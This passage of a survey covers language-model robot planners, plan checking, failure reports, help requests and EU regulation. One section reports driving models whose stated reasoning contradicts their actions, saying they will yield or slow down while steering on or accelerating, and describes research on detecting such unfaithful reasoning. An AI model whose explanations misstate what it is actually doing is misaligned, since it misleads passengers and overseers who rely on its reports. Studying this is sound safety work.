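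The participants were also very different from the operators of an offshore or underwater robot. They did short tasks at home for a small bonus and lost a few points for a crater. A professional operator might examine a report more critically, or might stop reading reports after hundreds of uneventful ones. A stronger test would use trained operators on longer missions, leave some craters out of the robot's map, and compare reports that the robot updates during the mission with reports it gives only at the start.

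## Robots that plan with language models and check their own plans

Conlon and colleagues' robot could simulate its whole route because its model of the grid contained every obstacle. A language-model planner, which uses a large language model to turn a request into robot actions or code, often has no such model. If someone asks it to put a drink can on the sofa, it can write a plausible plan even when the room has no can or the robot's arm can't reach the sofa. The plan would still sound plausible because the language model has learned from text how such tasks usually go.

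In *iAm.md*, Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues (2026) call this a grounding failure. Looking at the room solves only part of the problem, because a camera can show a can on the table but not whether this particular robot can pick it up.

The first planners of this kind also could not detect when a plan was going wrong. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) lists the lack of feedback during execution as a key limitation of early systems. Inner Monologue (2022) gave the language model text about the results of actions so that it could change the plan. REFLECT (2023) summarised a robot's experience so that a language model could explain a failure and suggest a correction. Later systems combined such feedback with explicit checks.

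Robots that plan with language models still fail often. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, had an average success rate of 22% when it controlled robots in 42 simulated tasks. The specially trained robot policies in the comparison did worse. Human operators controlling the robots remotely succeeded 76% of the time, according to benchmark figures that Fang, Yu and colleagues (2026) reproduce.

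### A robot that reads a description of itself

Guarino and colleagues used a simulated TIAGo, a wheeled robot with one arm. Its planner reads a text file called iAm.md that describes the robot's body, joints, sensors and software functions. A separate agent generates the file once for each deployment from the robot's standard description file, configuration and running software. The agent writes "unknown" for any value it can't establish.

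The planner is a language-model agent that can write programs and run them on the robot. Before it acts, it should check three things:

1. A map built from camera images contains the object and its location.
2. The description shows that the robot has what the action needs, such as an arm and a gripper.
3. The software interfaces for the action are running.

If some of the evidence is missing, the agent should record the request as blocked. Otherwise it writes a program, runs it and revises it when the robot's behaviour contradicts an assumption.

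The researchers tested the map separately in a scene with 12 objects. The map contained all 12 but listed one twice. Because of this kind of error, a robot told to collect every cup could search for a cup that doesn't exist.

The description can also be wrong. It dates from the start of the deployment, so it won't show that an arm has since lost accuracy. A check of the running software would detect a crashed controller, but probably not a worn joint. Guarino and colleagues leave it to future work to evaluate how well the agent generates descriptions for different robots.

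### What a closed gripper proves

For each software function, the file separates the conditions for accepting a command from the physical outcome. For example, when the gripper's controller reports success, it means only that the fingers have made the commanded movement within the permitted error. The robot has no sensor to detect whether there is a can between them, so the file lists "grasp retention" among the unknowns.

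A planner without this entry could equate "success" with "holding the can" and send the robot to the sofa without the can. Benjumea and colleagues' nuclear robot had a similar weakness, because its agent treated the robot as stopped as soon as it issued the command. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, also separate an attempted grasp from a confirmed one in the robot's record of a task.

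After writing "unknown", the planner still has to find the missing evidence, for example a camera image that shows the can leaving the table with the gripper. But the entry lets the robot report accurately: "I closed the gripper on the can, but I can't tell whether I am holding it."

### One run with the description, one without

To test iAm.md, Guarino and colleagues asked two copies of the same agent to grasp a drink can and place it on a sofa, but gave the file to only one of them. Both received a written specification of the program to build, which the researchers had taken from an existing solution after removing every fact about the robot. Each agent had 110 minutes and up to four attempts to submit a program that completed the task unattended after a simulator reset.

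| | With the description | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| First version of the program | 4.8 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
| First verified approach to the can | 7.8 minutes | 26.4 minutes |
| First verified grasp | 25.7 minutes | None |
| Successful grasp attempts | 4 of 10 | 0 of 19 |
| Verified program | 50.4 minutes | None in 110 minutes |
| Calls to the language model | 103 | 186 |

The agent without the file had to work out how to position the gripper by trial and error, and its first 13 attempts to calculate a suitable arm position failed. The file would have given it the limits it was trying to discover.

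This explanation is plausible, but there was only one simulated run per condition. If the file had made no difference, the agent that had it would still have come out ahead in about half of such pairs. All four successful grasps, out of 29 attempts, came in the run with the file. That would happen less than 1% of the time if the attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, but they weren't independent. Each agent kept adjusting a single program, so one early mistake could spoil every later attempt.

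The documented agent then adapted its program to move a cube to the opposite side of a table. The new version passed its first verification, which Guarino and colleagues count as generalisation. Adapting the program took 94.5 minutes, almost twice as long as developing the original. No agent built a program for the cube from scratch, so it isn't clear whether adapting the old one saved time.

A bigger gap is that both requests were possible. The researchers report no test with a missing object or an action beyond the robot's abilities, where the correct answer would have been "blocked". The comparison suggests that a description helps an agent write a working program, but it doesn't show that the agent will refuse when it should.

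The agent that writes the program also decides whether the evidence for it is good enough. The design does not yet have a separate monitor like the one in certified control, but Guarino and colleagues plan to add an independent safety check on movements before they use physical robots.

### Checking a plan before the robot moves

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, do put a separate program between the language model and the robot. It keeps a graph of rooms, objects and relations, such as "the potato is inside the fridge". It also stores preconditions and effects for nine actions, including grasping, opening and switching on. The check works as follows:

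1. The language model writes a plan.
2. The program simulates the plan on the graph and stops at the first action whose preconditions fail.
3. If the rules imply a correction, the program makes it and simulates the plan again.
4. At the end, the program checks that the plan reaches the goal, closes every container it opened and switches off dangerous appliances.
5. If a problem remains that the program can't repair, it describes the problem to the language model, which has up to five attempts in total.

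Suppose the language model produces a plan to walk to the potato, grasp it and put it on the table, but the potato is in a closed fridge. The program inserts steps to go to the fridge and open it, and later adds a step to close it, without querying the language model again.

Wang and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated household tasks with two small language models. The tasks needed about 12 actions on average.

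| What happens to the plan | Success with Qwen3-4B | Success with Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The robot carries it out unchecked | 21.8% | 41.2% |
| The language model corrects errors that the check finds | 55.4% | 76.4% |
| The program makes the repairs that follow from its rules | 67.7% | 76.2% |
| The program repairs what it can, and the language model corrects the rest | 88.8% | 91.8% |

Telling a small model about an error often wasn't enough. Qwen3-4B did worse with an average of 3.4 attempts than when the program repaired its first plan.

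Larger models also benefited from GAVEL. On 100 longer requests, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.6% of the time alone and 99.2% with GAVEL. Its success rate alone was low partly because the requests contained almost four tasks on average. If tasks fail independently, a planner that gets each one right 70% of the time will complete about a quarter of such requests (0.7^3.9 ≈ 0.25).

The 99.2% measures how well the plans follow rules more than how well the robot moves objects. The simulator used the same nine actions, with similar rules about when each can happen, so a plan that passed the check would usually pass the test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their graph leaves out geometry, so it can't show that a milk carton blocks the arm's path to the potato. The graph also marks a plate as washed once the dishwasher has run, but Gao and colleagues point out that cleanliness needs its own observable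 criterion.

GAVEL doesn't solve the problem of absent objects either. If a user asks for the potato from the fridge, the software records that the potato is in the fridge because the user said so. If an object's location is unknown, the software gives each room the robot can reach a probability of containing it. These probabilities add up to 1, which leaves no chance that the object is somewhere else or doesn't exist. A robot sent to fetch a can that doesn't exist would therefore search room after room.

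When the object does exist, it makes sense to consider several rooms, because the room the software rated most likely was correct only 47% of the time. The robot travelled 5.4% less by also considering the other rooms and reordering its tasks as it searched.

*OntoPlan* (2026) describes a system that relies less on language models. Language-model agents interpret the request and ask for clarification, but a classical planner produces the plan from stated rules. The system assumes the robot can observe the whole scene, so someone still has to make sure the recorded scene matches the real one.

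### Checking each step on camera

A plan can pass every check in advance and still fail if, say, a cup slips. *Cybo-Waiter* (Ren, Ge and colleagues, 2026) therefore checks conditions while the robot works. The robot is a Unitree G1, a humanoid with a depth camera on its head.

A vision-language model divides a request such as "help me tidy up the desk" into steps. For each step, it writes preconditions, success conditions, a time limit and a maximum number of retries. Separate software, called the supervisor, locates the relevant objects in the camera images and tests the conditions.

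A condition counts as met only if it holds for a set number of consecutive frames. If noise makes a false condition look true in one frame out of five, and the errors are independent, the condition will look true throughout a given run of ten frames only about once in 10 million times (0.2¹⁰). The rule gives much less protection against an error that persists, such as a reflection that looks like a cup in every frame.

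If a precondition fails, the supervisor marks the step as blocked. If the success conditions are still unmet when time runs out, it marks the step as failed. It then sends the planner the failed condition and measurements, such as the height of an object above its support. The robot can look again, adjust its movement, retry the step or request a new plan.

Ren and colleagues compared the robot with and without the supervisor in ten trials of each task:

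| Task | Without the supervisor | With the supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy the desk | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Sort objects on a table | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Bring someone a drink | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The supervisor helped by the same amount in every task, and the tests used a physical robot in a cluttered office. But there were only 30 trials per condition, with 24 successes with the supervisor and 18 without it. If the supervisor had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about 16% of the time.

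A more basic concern is that the model that writes the plan also writes the conditions for success. In the example that Ren and colleagues print, the robot has to put a cup into a container, but the success condition is that the table supports the cup for ten frames. A cup that starts on the table already meets this condition, so the supervisor could mark the step as done before the robot touches anything. The condition should be that the cup is inside the container, which their notation can express. More careful measurement would not correct this kind of mistake, though the example may only be meant to show the format.

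### Telling the planner what went wrong

EMERGE-Policy, by Fang and colleagues, focuses more on what happens after a check fails. A main agent, also based on a language model, divides the request into subgoals, each with an object, the intended change and a criterion for completion. Other agents examine the camera images and return short, structured results, so the main agent doesn't have to process everything they examined.

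When a monitoring or verification agent detects a failure, its report contains:

- the evidence it observed;
- the type of failure;
- any relevant changes in the scene;
- a likely cause, if it can infer one.

The main agent then decides whether to retry, add a recovery step or change the whole plan. If it adds a recovery step, it does that first and then returns to the interrupted plan. If recovery keeps failing, for example twice in a row, it replans.

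The reports can correct a misleading success message. In one example, the robot must move its arm away from a button. The command returns a success message, but an agent monitoring the scene reports that the arm still blocks the view of the button. The main agent can then order another movement instead of continuing.

Fang and colleagues tested the system on LIBERO-Plus, a set of simulated tabletop tasks with altered conditions such as lighting and camera position. The full system succeeded 93.9% of the time. They report 91.2% for a version without the verification and monitoring agents, which is 2.7 percentage points lower. However, the seven separate scores for that version average 90.0%, a difference of about 4 points from the full system.

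Another component scores the predicted results of five possible movements before the robot makes one, and it can also judge whether a subgoal is complete. Removing it lowered performance by 8.3 points. Choosing a good movement probably mattered more than reporting a bad one afterwards.

The main agent had five extra camera views and more time steps than the benchmark normally allows. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the overall score doesn't show which part of the system put it ahead of others.

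In another test, a real robot had to build a pyramid from six paper cups. Its success rate fell from 94% to 86% when someone interrupted it and took apart what it had built, and to 85% when the cameras changed. The robot did 30 trials per disturbance, which can't give a rate of 85% (25 successes are 83% and 26 are 87%), so the published figures may average several stages of the task.

### Whether the stated reason caused the action

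The "likely cause" in a failure report is a model's interpretation, even when the evidence beside it is a measurement. Similarly, when a robot writes out its reasoning before it acts, the text may not reflect the process that produced the action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes faithful reasoning, which does reflect that process, from reasoning that is merely useful, which may improve the robot's performance without being the reason for what it does.

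The researchers' evidence comes from self-driving models that describe the scene, justify a manoeuvre and then produce a path for the car. In one test, they edited a cyclist into the road ahead. Alpamayo-1.5 generated text saying that the car would yield, but its path steered without slowing down. Another model generated text saying that the car should slow down, but then increased its speed. Either text would have falsely reassured a passenger.

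Foutter and colleagues trained a separate model to detect such contradictions and used it to train a driving model. On unseen German roads, 61.4% of the driving model's outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to follow the right path. Path error, the measured distance from an expert's recorded path, increased by about 4%. The new model still did poorly on rare hazards, recognising the hazard and responding for the right reason in five of 66 edited scenes (7.6%), compared with three for Alpamayo-1.5. Another language model judged the consistency and the responses to hazards.

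Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that a model's written justification can be consistent with its path and still be unfaithful. The model could have chosen the path in some other way.

Robot arms can also contradict their own plans. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) show an arm whose text plan correctly names the soup while its gripper reaches for the cream cheese. To address this, they generate several possible movements, simulate each one and have a vision-language model select the one that best matches the text. This improved results by up to 15% on tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways. Wu and colleagues call the match between text and movement "faithfulness", but a match alone doesn't show that the text caused the movement. The selection step does give the text some influence, because the software uses the text to choose the movement.

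A more direct test is to change the text of a robot's reasoning and see whether the robot acts differently. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) tested this by swapping the objects named in the reasoning. The swaps changed the robot's movements, mainly in tasks where only the language identified the goal.

*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports a similar test with the user's instruction. Replacing a noun often had only a small effect on how frequently the robot completed the original task. A robot told to fetch a different object often carried on as before, presumably because the scene resembled one from its training. The effect was again larger in a group of tasks that differ mainly in their goals. Both results suggest that text matters most when the scene leaves several goals open, and that the robot may act the same way regardless of the text when the scene makes one goal obvious.

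A recorded check is more reliable evidence of why the decision it controls was made. When GAVEL adds "open the fridge" to a plan, it does so because a precondition failed, and its output identifies the failure. The record is part of how the decision came about, as in the trace-based explanations of Koeman and colleagues. But it explains only the added step, not why the language model included a potato in the plan. A useful message to an operator would separate the check's result from the language model's explanation: "Check failed: the cup was not in the container after 30 seconds. Possible cause, suggested by the language model: the cup slipped."

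## Robots that report a failure or a doubt and ask for help

A report of a failed check is only useful if the reader can tell what to do next. "The cup was not in the container" could mean that the cup slipped, that it is too wide for the opening or that the camera can't see it, and each needs a different response. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested what a report must contain for people who aren't robotics experts to find the right remedy.

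### One failure in four wordings

The researchers simulated a Fetch robot that had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Each run ended in a failure with one of six causes. In one case, the object was there but the robot's view of it was blocked. Participants received one of these four reports (the last two are slightly shortened) or no report at all:

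| Content of the report | Wording |
|---|---|
| Failed action | "Robot could not find the object." |
| Failed action and cause | "Robot could not find the object because the object is hidden from view." |
| Previous action and failed action | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object. |
| Previous action, failed action and cause | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |

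The cause of a failure matters because the robot's detection step fails in the same way whether the object is hidden or missing. Someone who reads only that the robot couldn't find the milk doesn't know whether to move the cereal box that is hiding it or get a carton from the fridge.

Das and colleagues recruited 80 people through Mechanical Turk. They excluded 10 who made no mistakes even without a report, which left 13 to 15 people per condition. Participants first watched six failures without a report, then twelve with the type of report assigned to them. For each failure, they had to identify the cause and suggest a solution. The researchers measured how much each person's F1 score improved between the two stages. This score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong answers and missed cases.

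People identified the failure better when the robot's report gave a cause than when there was no report (p = 0.0012) or the report gave no cause (p = 0.014). They also chose better solutions when the report gave a cause than when there was no report (p = 0.007). The full report, which gave the previous action and the cause, was especially helpful for faults inside the robot's hardware or software, which have no visible sign.

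Das and colleagues recommend including the previous action in the report, but the evidence for this is weaker. They found that people did better with a report that included this history than with no report, which could be due to the rest of the report. A fairer test would compare the same report with and without the history, and they give no significant result for that comparison.

None of these reports includes instructions for the person. In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues, 2023), the robot also asked for specific help. A two-armed Baxter robot filled a shelf with each of 55 participants. In its shortest message, it said that it couldn't carry an object and added, "Carry it for me." In a longer version, it also explained that the object was too heavy for its arm, and in the longest, it also said what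 it had already managed to do. Whether people resolved a failure depended on the type of failure and the detail in the message. Their satisfaction also depended on what the robot had told them in earlier rounds, so a short message may be enough by the fourth failure even if it was too short for the first.

### Help on request

A remote operator may also have to take over the robot's arm. Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures*, tested this with a Fetch robot that picked up rubbish and a smaller robot that carried it away. A language model chose their actions. When the Fetch failed to detect, pick up or place an object, the model could trigger another attempt or send the operator a request for help.

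The operator then controlled the Fetch through a virtual-reality headset and described in ordinary language what they had done. The language model needs this second report to update its plan. Otherwise, it might send the robot back for a bottle the operator has already picked up.

Twelve people tried three ways of working, with 25 minutes for each and six pieces of rubbish to collect. These are the average numbers collected:

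| | Operator controls everything | Robot asks for help | Robot works alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rubbish | 2.7 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Easy items | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Difficult items | 1.5 | 0.66 | 0 |

Asking for help was significantly better than full autonomy (p = 0.0058). Without help, the robot tended to repeat an action that couldn't succeed, such as searching for an object it had dropped without noticing. The difference between help on request and full human control was not significant (p = 0.25), but a test with 12 people could easily miss a real difference of that size.

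The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which people rate a task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. Overall scores did not differ significantly between the three ways of working (p = 0.064). Ratings of mental demand, physical demand and effort did differ significantly across the three, but none of the planned comparisons between pairs was significant. Some participants said that help on request was less tiring, but the scores don't establish this.

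The order of the trials makes both results harder to interpret. Everyone first had full control of the robot, then helped it on request, then watched it work alone. By the second trial they had spent 55 minutes practising and using the controls, which may have made them more skilled, more tired or both.

The requests could also have been clearer. One example was "The target object could not be found, so please grasp it instead." Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that the robot did worse with difficult items partly because participants sent written instructions instead of taking control. Written instructions don't help much when the robot can't perform the action, so the request should state that the person needs to move the arm.

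### A button for "something went wrong"

A robot can ask for help with a failure only if it notices the failure. Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, relied on the customer to notice instead. Their robot took orders and served items in a mock restaurant, and the customer could press a single button on a tablet when the robot did something wrong.

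The button signals to the robot only that something has failed. A language model then has to infer the mistake and the correction from the order and the list of actions so far. For example, if the robot has just picked up a drink, the model may infer that it is the wrong drink and make the robot look for the right one.

| | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Successful tasks | 21 of 38 (55%) | 43 of 50 (86%) |
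| "Did you feel that the robot's behavior was unexpected?" (out of 5) | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| "Did you feel anxious about the robot's behavior at times?" (out of 5) | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Without the button, eight of the 43 successful tasks would have failed, leaving 35 successes in 50 tasks, or 70%. About half of the improvement therefore came from tasks in which the button made no difference. Different people took part in the two conditions, and with so few tasks, the gap between 55% and 70% could easily be due to chance.

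Over 90% of users never pressed the button, and Terashima and colleagues suggest that its presence alone made people less anxious. This is plausible, but those users also saw a robot that got more orders right, which would probably have reassured them anyway.

The person doesn't have to explain anything, so they don't need to understand the robot, and even children could use the button. But a customer who ordered tea and sees coffee arriving knows what is wrong, and the button doesn't convey this. The language model has to infer the problem from the robot's records, which may contain the mistake. If the robot misheard "tea" as "coffee", its records show a correct delivery. The safest response would be for the robot to ask for the order again.

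Guessing the cause of a failure is easier in a restaurant, where most failures came from misheard orders and misrecognised objects, than in inspection work, where a robot can fail in many more ways. An engineer who later read the inspection robot's log would also find the model's guess about the fault but not what the person saw.

### Deciding when to ask

A robot can also ask for help before it makes a mistake. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, a method for deciding when a language-model planner should ask. For example, someone might tell a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The software then gives the model all five as a multiple-choice question and scores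 each answer by the probability the model assigns to it.

Language models can give wrong answers high scores, so a rule such as "act if the score is above 80%" guarantees nothing. KnowNo sets its threshold by conformal prediction, the method that FIPER uses for its alarms:

1. Engineers collect N past requests and label the correct option for each.
2. For each request, the software calculates 1 minus the score of the correct option. A high value means that the model gave the right answer a low score.
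3. The user chooses an acceptable failure rate, ε. The software sorts the values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. This value is called q̂.
4. For a new request, the software keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.
5. If exactly one option remains, the robot acts. Otherwise, it asks.

For example, suppose that there are nine past requests and the acceptable failure rate is 20%. The correct options had these scores (all the numbers in this example are invented):

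0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30, 0.10

The position is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth value of 1 minus the score is 0.70, so the threshold is 0.30. The robot then receives two new requests:

| Option | "Put the bowl in the microwave" | "Put the plastic bowl in the microwave" |
|---|---|---|
| Move the plastic bowl | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Move the metal bowl | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Move both bowls | 0.08 | 0.03 |
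| Move neither bowl | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| An option not listed here | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| **Result** | Two options remain, so the robot asks | One option remains, so the robot acts |

The method works because a new request from the same source as the old ones is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With nine old requests and one new one, there are ten places. The software discards the correct option only if the new request takes one of the two worst places, which happens 20% of the time.

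A stricter target needs more data. For a failure rate of 5%, the position would be 10 × 0.95 = 9.5, which rounds up to 10. With only nine values, the software would have to keep every option, so the robot would always ask. KnowNo's developers used 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for tasks with several steps. In a longer task, each step affects the next, so they treat the whole sequence as one case and use the lowest score among its steps.

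### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that the remaining options include the correct one for at least 1 − ε of requests. This guarantee holds even if the language model's scores are poor, because a worse model makes the robot ask for help more often. In one comparison with a target of 85%, replacing Google's PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5 increased the share of requests that needed help from 67% to 86%. With both models, 87% of plans were correct.

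Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a correct option leads to a completed task only under further conditions. New requests must come from the same distribution as the past ones, and the text given to the model must describe the relevant objects. The person must answer correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the plan. In the kitchen tests, 87% of the plans were correct but only 76% of the tasks succeeded, below the 85% target.

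The guarantee is also an average over all requests, including those for which the robot asks for help, so it doesn't limit the failure rate to 15% when the robot acts without asking. If the robot asks for help with 67 of 100 requests and acts alone on the other 33, the guarantee allows 15 failures. In the worst case, all 15 would be among those 33, and the robot would be wrong 45% of the time when it didn't ask. An operator who assumed that the robot was 85% reliable whenever it didn't ask could be badly misled.

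The robot may also ask for help very often. In a test where an arm sorted toy food with a target success rate of 75%, it asked at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. It needed the help, since only 41% of its plans were correct without it.

### From unclear requests to impossible ones

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a 2026 survey, describes later work that separates ambiguity from difficulty. A person's answer can resolve an ambiguous request, but it won't help a robot whose arm can't do the job.

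Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, therefore apply conformal prediction to movements that the robot could actually make. The robot generates ten possible movements, and a learned model predicts their results. A vision-language model describes the results and scores them against the request, along with "none of the above". The robot's response depends on which options remain:

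| Remaining options | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| One movement | Carries it out |
| Several options | Asks what the person meant |
| Only "none of the above" | Asks the person to correct its movement, and learns from the correction |

With ambiguous requests, asking questions raised the success rate by 15 percentage points over a similar method without calibration. But an overconfident model can make the robot ask too often, because the threshold has to fall until it includes correct answers with very low scores. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't solve this, and in some tests the robot then asked almost every time. Having the model list what the person might mean worked better. For "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", the model would consider both a left-handed and a right-handed user.

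When the robot had to put a cup in a bin, people intervened for 6% of the steps if the robot asked for help, compared with 10% if they decided for themselves when to step in. However, Yuan and colleagues count each question as one step, no matter how long the person takes to answer, which favours a robot that asks questions.

*CoFineLLM* (2025) instead trains the language model itself so that the robot needs less help. It reports substantially fewer help requests, including in successful tests on real robots with tasks and surroundings unlike those used for calibration. The statistical guarantee doesn't cover such unfamiliar cases, so the evidence for them comes from the tests.

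### What an interruption costs

Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, measured how a robot's questions affect the person who has to answer them. Thirty participants each memorised ten words and walked to a workstation to write them down. On the way, a robot asked where they were going so that it could bring the right pen. Over 450 trials, the questions made participants' memory only slightly worse, but they rated the robot as significantly less helpful when it asked.

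The experiment may exaggerate how much people dislike useful questions. A hidden operator controlled the robot and always made it bring the right pen, whatever the participant answered, so the question never improved the result. The trial without a question always came first, so people may have been more tired or bored by the time the robot started asking.

A robot that never asks for help also makes work for people, because someone has to watch it. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people supervise a four-legged Spot robot as it explored, while also checking the objects it had detected. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions in random order. In one, the robot sent no alerts. In another, it followed fixed rules, such as sending an alert after moving less than 4 cm in 12 seconds. In the third, it used a policy trained on past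 missions that took into account the robot's chance of making progress alone and how much human help was likely to achieve.

| | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts that led to useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants' workload was highest when the robot never interrupted them. They said that alerts saved them from monitoring it continuously, especially while they were busy checking objects. The learned policy led to lower workload and more area explored than the fixed rules, though more than a third of its alerts led to no useful help. Trust did not differ significantly between the sessions, as in the first of Conlon and colleagues' experiments with confidence reports.

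KnowNo uses conformal prediction to set its threshold according to how often its options must include the right one. The threshold is the same however busy the operator is.

### Failures that nobody notices

A robot can't ask about a problem its software doesn't detect. If KnowNo's object detector misses the metal bowl, the language model may list only one sensible action, and the robot will act without asking. This would be harmless if the person meant the plastic bowl, but the robot would have no reason to check which bowl they meant. Hasegawa and colleagues say they did not examine in detail what happens when their robot misjudges whether an action has failed.

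With the restaurant button, the person has to notice failures instead of the robot, and people can miss them too. Terashima and colleagues report eight button presses and eight rescued tasks, which suggests that nobody pressed the button in the seven tasks that failed. They confirm that some users didn't notice a failure. The participants were watching the robot closely at an event, and the researchers expect people to catch fewer failures in ordinary use. An operator supervising several robots would probably catch even fewer.

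A robot could combine the two methods by asking for help when it detects a problem and providing a button for people to press when it misses one. But both methods would fail if the robot delivered a sealed box with the wrong medicine inside and neither it nor the customer checked the contents.

### Convincing but wrong

A clear explanation can also lead someone to fix the wrong thing. After their first experiment, Das and colleagues trained a neural network to write the full type of report. In an office it had not seen during training, its reports were correct 81.8% of the time on average. Some of its mistakes would be hard for a user to spot, such as when it reported that an object was too far away but the real cause was an error in the robot's controller.

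In a second study with 41 people, these generated reports helped as much as the handwritten ones, with no significant difference (p = 0.97 for identifying the failure), but each group had only 12 to 15 people. The researchers had also trained ten versions of the network, chosen the one that did best on the office failures, and used those same failures in the study. They don't report separately how people responded when the explanation was wrong.

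Other evidence suggests that people might well believe a robot's explanation even when it is wrong. In *REX* (2024), an online study of robots that repair their own failures, repairs and explanations increased trust and satisfaction. The explanations also helped people see a repair as deliberate rather than as a malfunction. This is useful when the repair is right, but it could also make a mistaken repair look intentional. In a study by Conlon and colleagues, participants tended to follow even random confidence reports, and a language model's explanation may not be faithful.

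The person's attempt to help can expose some of these errors. If they move the milk closer and the robot still doesn't drive to the table, distance was probably not the problem. The robot should then withdraw its explanation and report that moving the milk didn't help, so the person doesn't keep trying it.

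## What standards and law ask a robot to tell its user

European Union law will soon require the makers of some machines to explain a robot's behaviour. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements a machine must meet before anyone may sell it or put it into service in the EU. According to the Northern Ireland Assembly, it starts to apply on 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive.

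### A duty to explain, listed under ergonomics

Annex III of the Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers, where relevant, to adapt certain machines to respond appropriately to people, in words or through gestures and movement. Such a machine must also tell operators its planned actions, for example "what it is going to do and why", in a "comprehensible" way. Operators include the people who install, clean, maintain, repair or move the machine, so an engineer who fetches a stopped robot counts as one.

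The duty concerns planned actions, so the inspection robot with 35 Wh would have to announce that it was going to skip point 4. Explaining this afterwards would not be enough.

The wording is weaker in context than when quoted alone. It is the last of seven ergonomic principles that a manufacturer must take into account to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. The requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists. If the state of the art doesn't allow a manufacturer to meet a requirement fully, the machine must come as close as possible. Another of the seven principles is to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. This fits with what Jiang and colleagues found, that supervisors had the highest workload when their robot never alerted them.

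The duty covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. The EU regulation does not include "self-evolving" in its definitions, but a recital (an introductory statement that explains a law's purpose) refers to machines that can learn new actions and become more autonomous.

The battery robot probably isn't self-evolving by that description, because it makes new plans with fixed rules. If it raises its energy estimate from 7 Wh to 8 Wh per point after a mission, it has learned something, but hardly a new action. The duty may therefore apply mainly to robots that learn, whose reasons are often the hardest to recover. It may not apply to the agents of Koeman and colleagues, whose reasons could be recovered from a log.

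The regulation also excludes several kinds of machine. The table shows how the exclusions would probably affect robots like those in earlier sections.

| Robot | Does the Machinery Regulation apply? |
|---|---|
| Inspection robot on a fixed offshore platform | Yes |
| Inspection robot installed on a mobile offshore unit | No |
| Rover in a nuclear waste store | Yes, unless its design is specific to nuclear sites and compliance could undermine nuclear safety |
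| Drone | Only where EU aviation law doesn't already cover the same safety requirements |
| Underwater vehicle | Unclear, because the exclusion for seagoing vessels does not mention underwater robots |
| Self-driving car | No, because road vehicles have their own approval rules |
| Research prototype for temporary use in a laboratory | No |

### Records and fixed limits

The Machinery Regulation also requires a self-evolving machine to be able to record data about the safety-related decisions of software that performs a safety function, and the data must remain available for one year. For machines in general, a log of interventions and of new versions of the safety software must remain available for five years after each upload.

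Both records exist only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a reasoned request. These provisions do not give the operator or a private accident investigator access to the records. They also cover only some of a robot's decisions. Skipping point 4 to save energy is probably not a safety function, so the robot would not have to record its reasons. If the weld at point 4 failed two years later, even a safety record from that day might no longer exist.

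The regulation is stricter about who may change the criteria. The manufacturer sets the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor an operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If raising one of the Husky's adjustable fault thresholds could endanger someone, that threshold would therefore need a maximum that no operator could exceed. A future version of ROSA could learn its own minimum visibility only if a wrong value couldn't put anyone at risk.

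### From a manual to a running commentary

The Machinery Regulation does not specify how detailed an explanation has to be. IEEE 7001-2021, a voluntary standard from the engineering association IEEE, offers a scale of transparency. The draft, described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), defines levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 separately for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. According to IEEE's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, the published standard also has five levels for each group, from minimally acceptable to stringent.

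The next table applies the user levels to the battery robot.

| Level | What the user receives | The inspection robot with 35 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The robot returns with three inspections instead of four |
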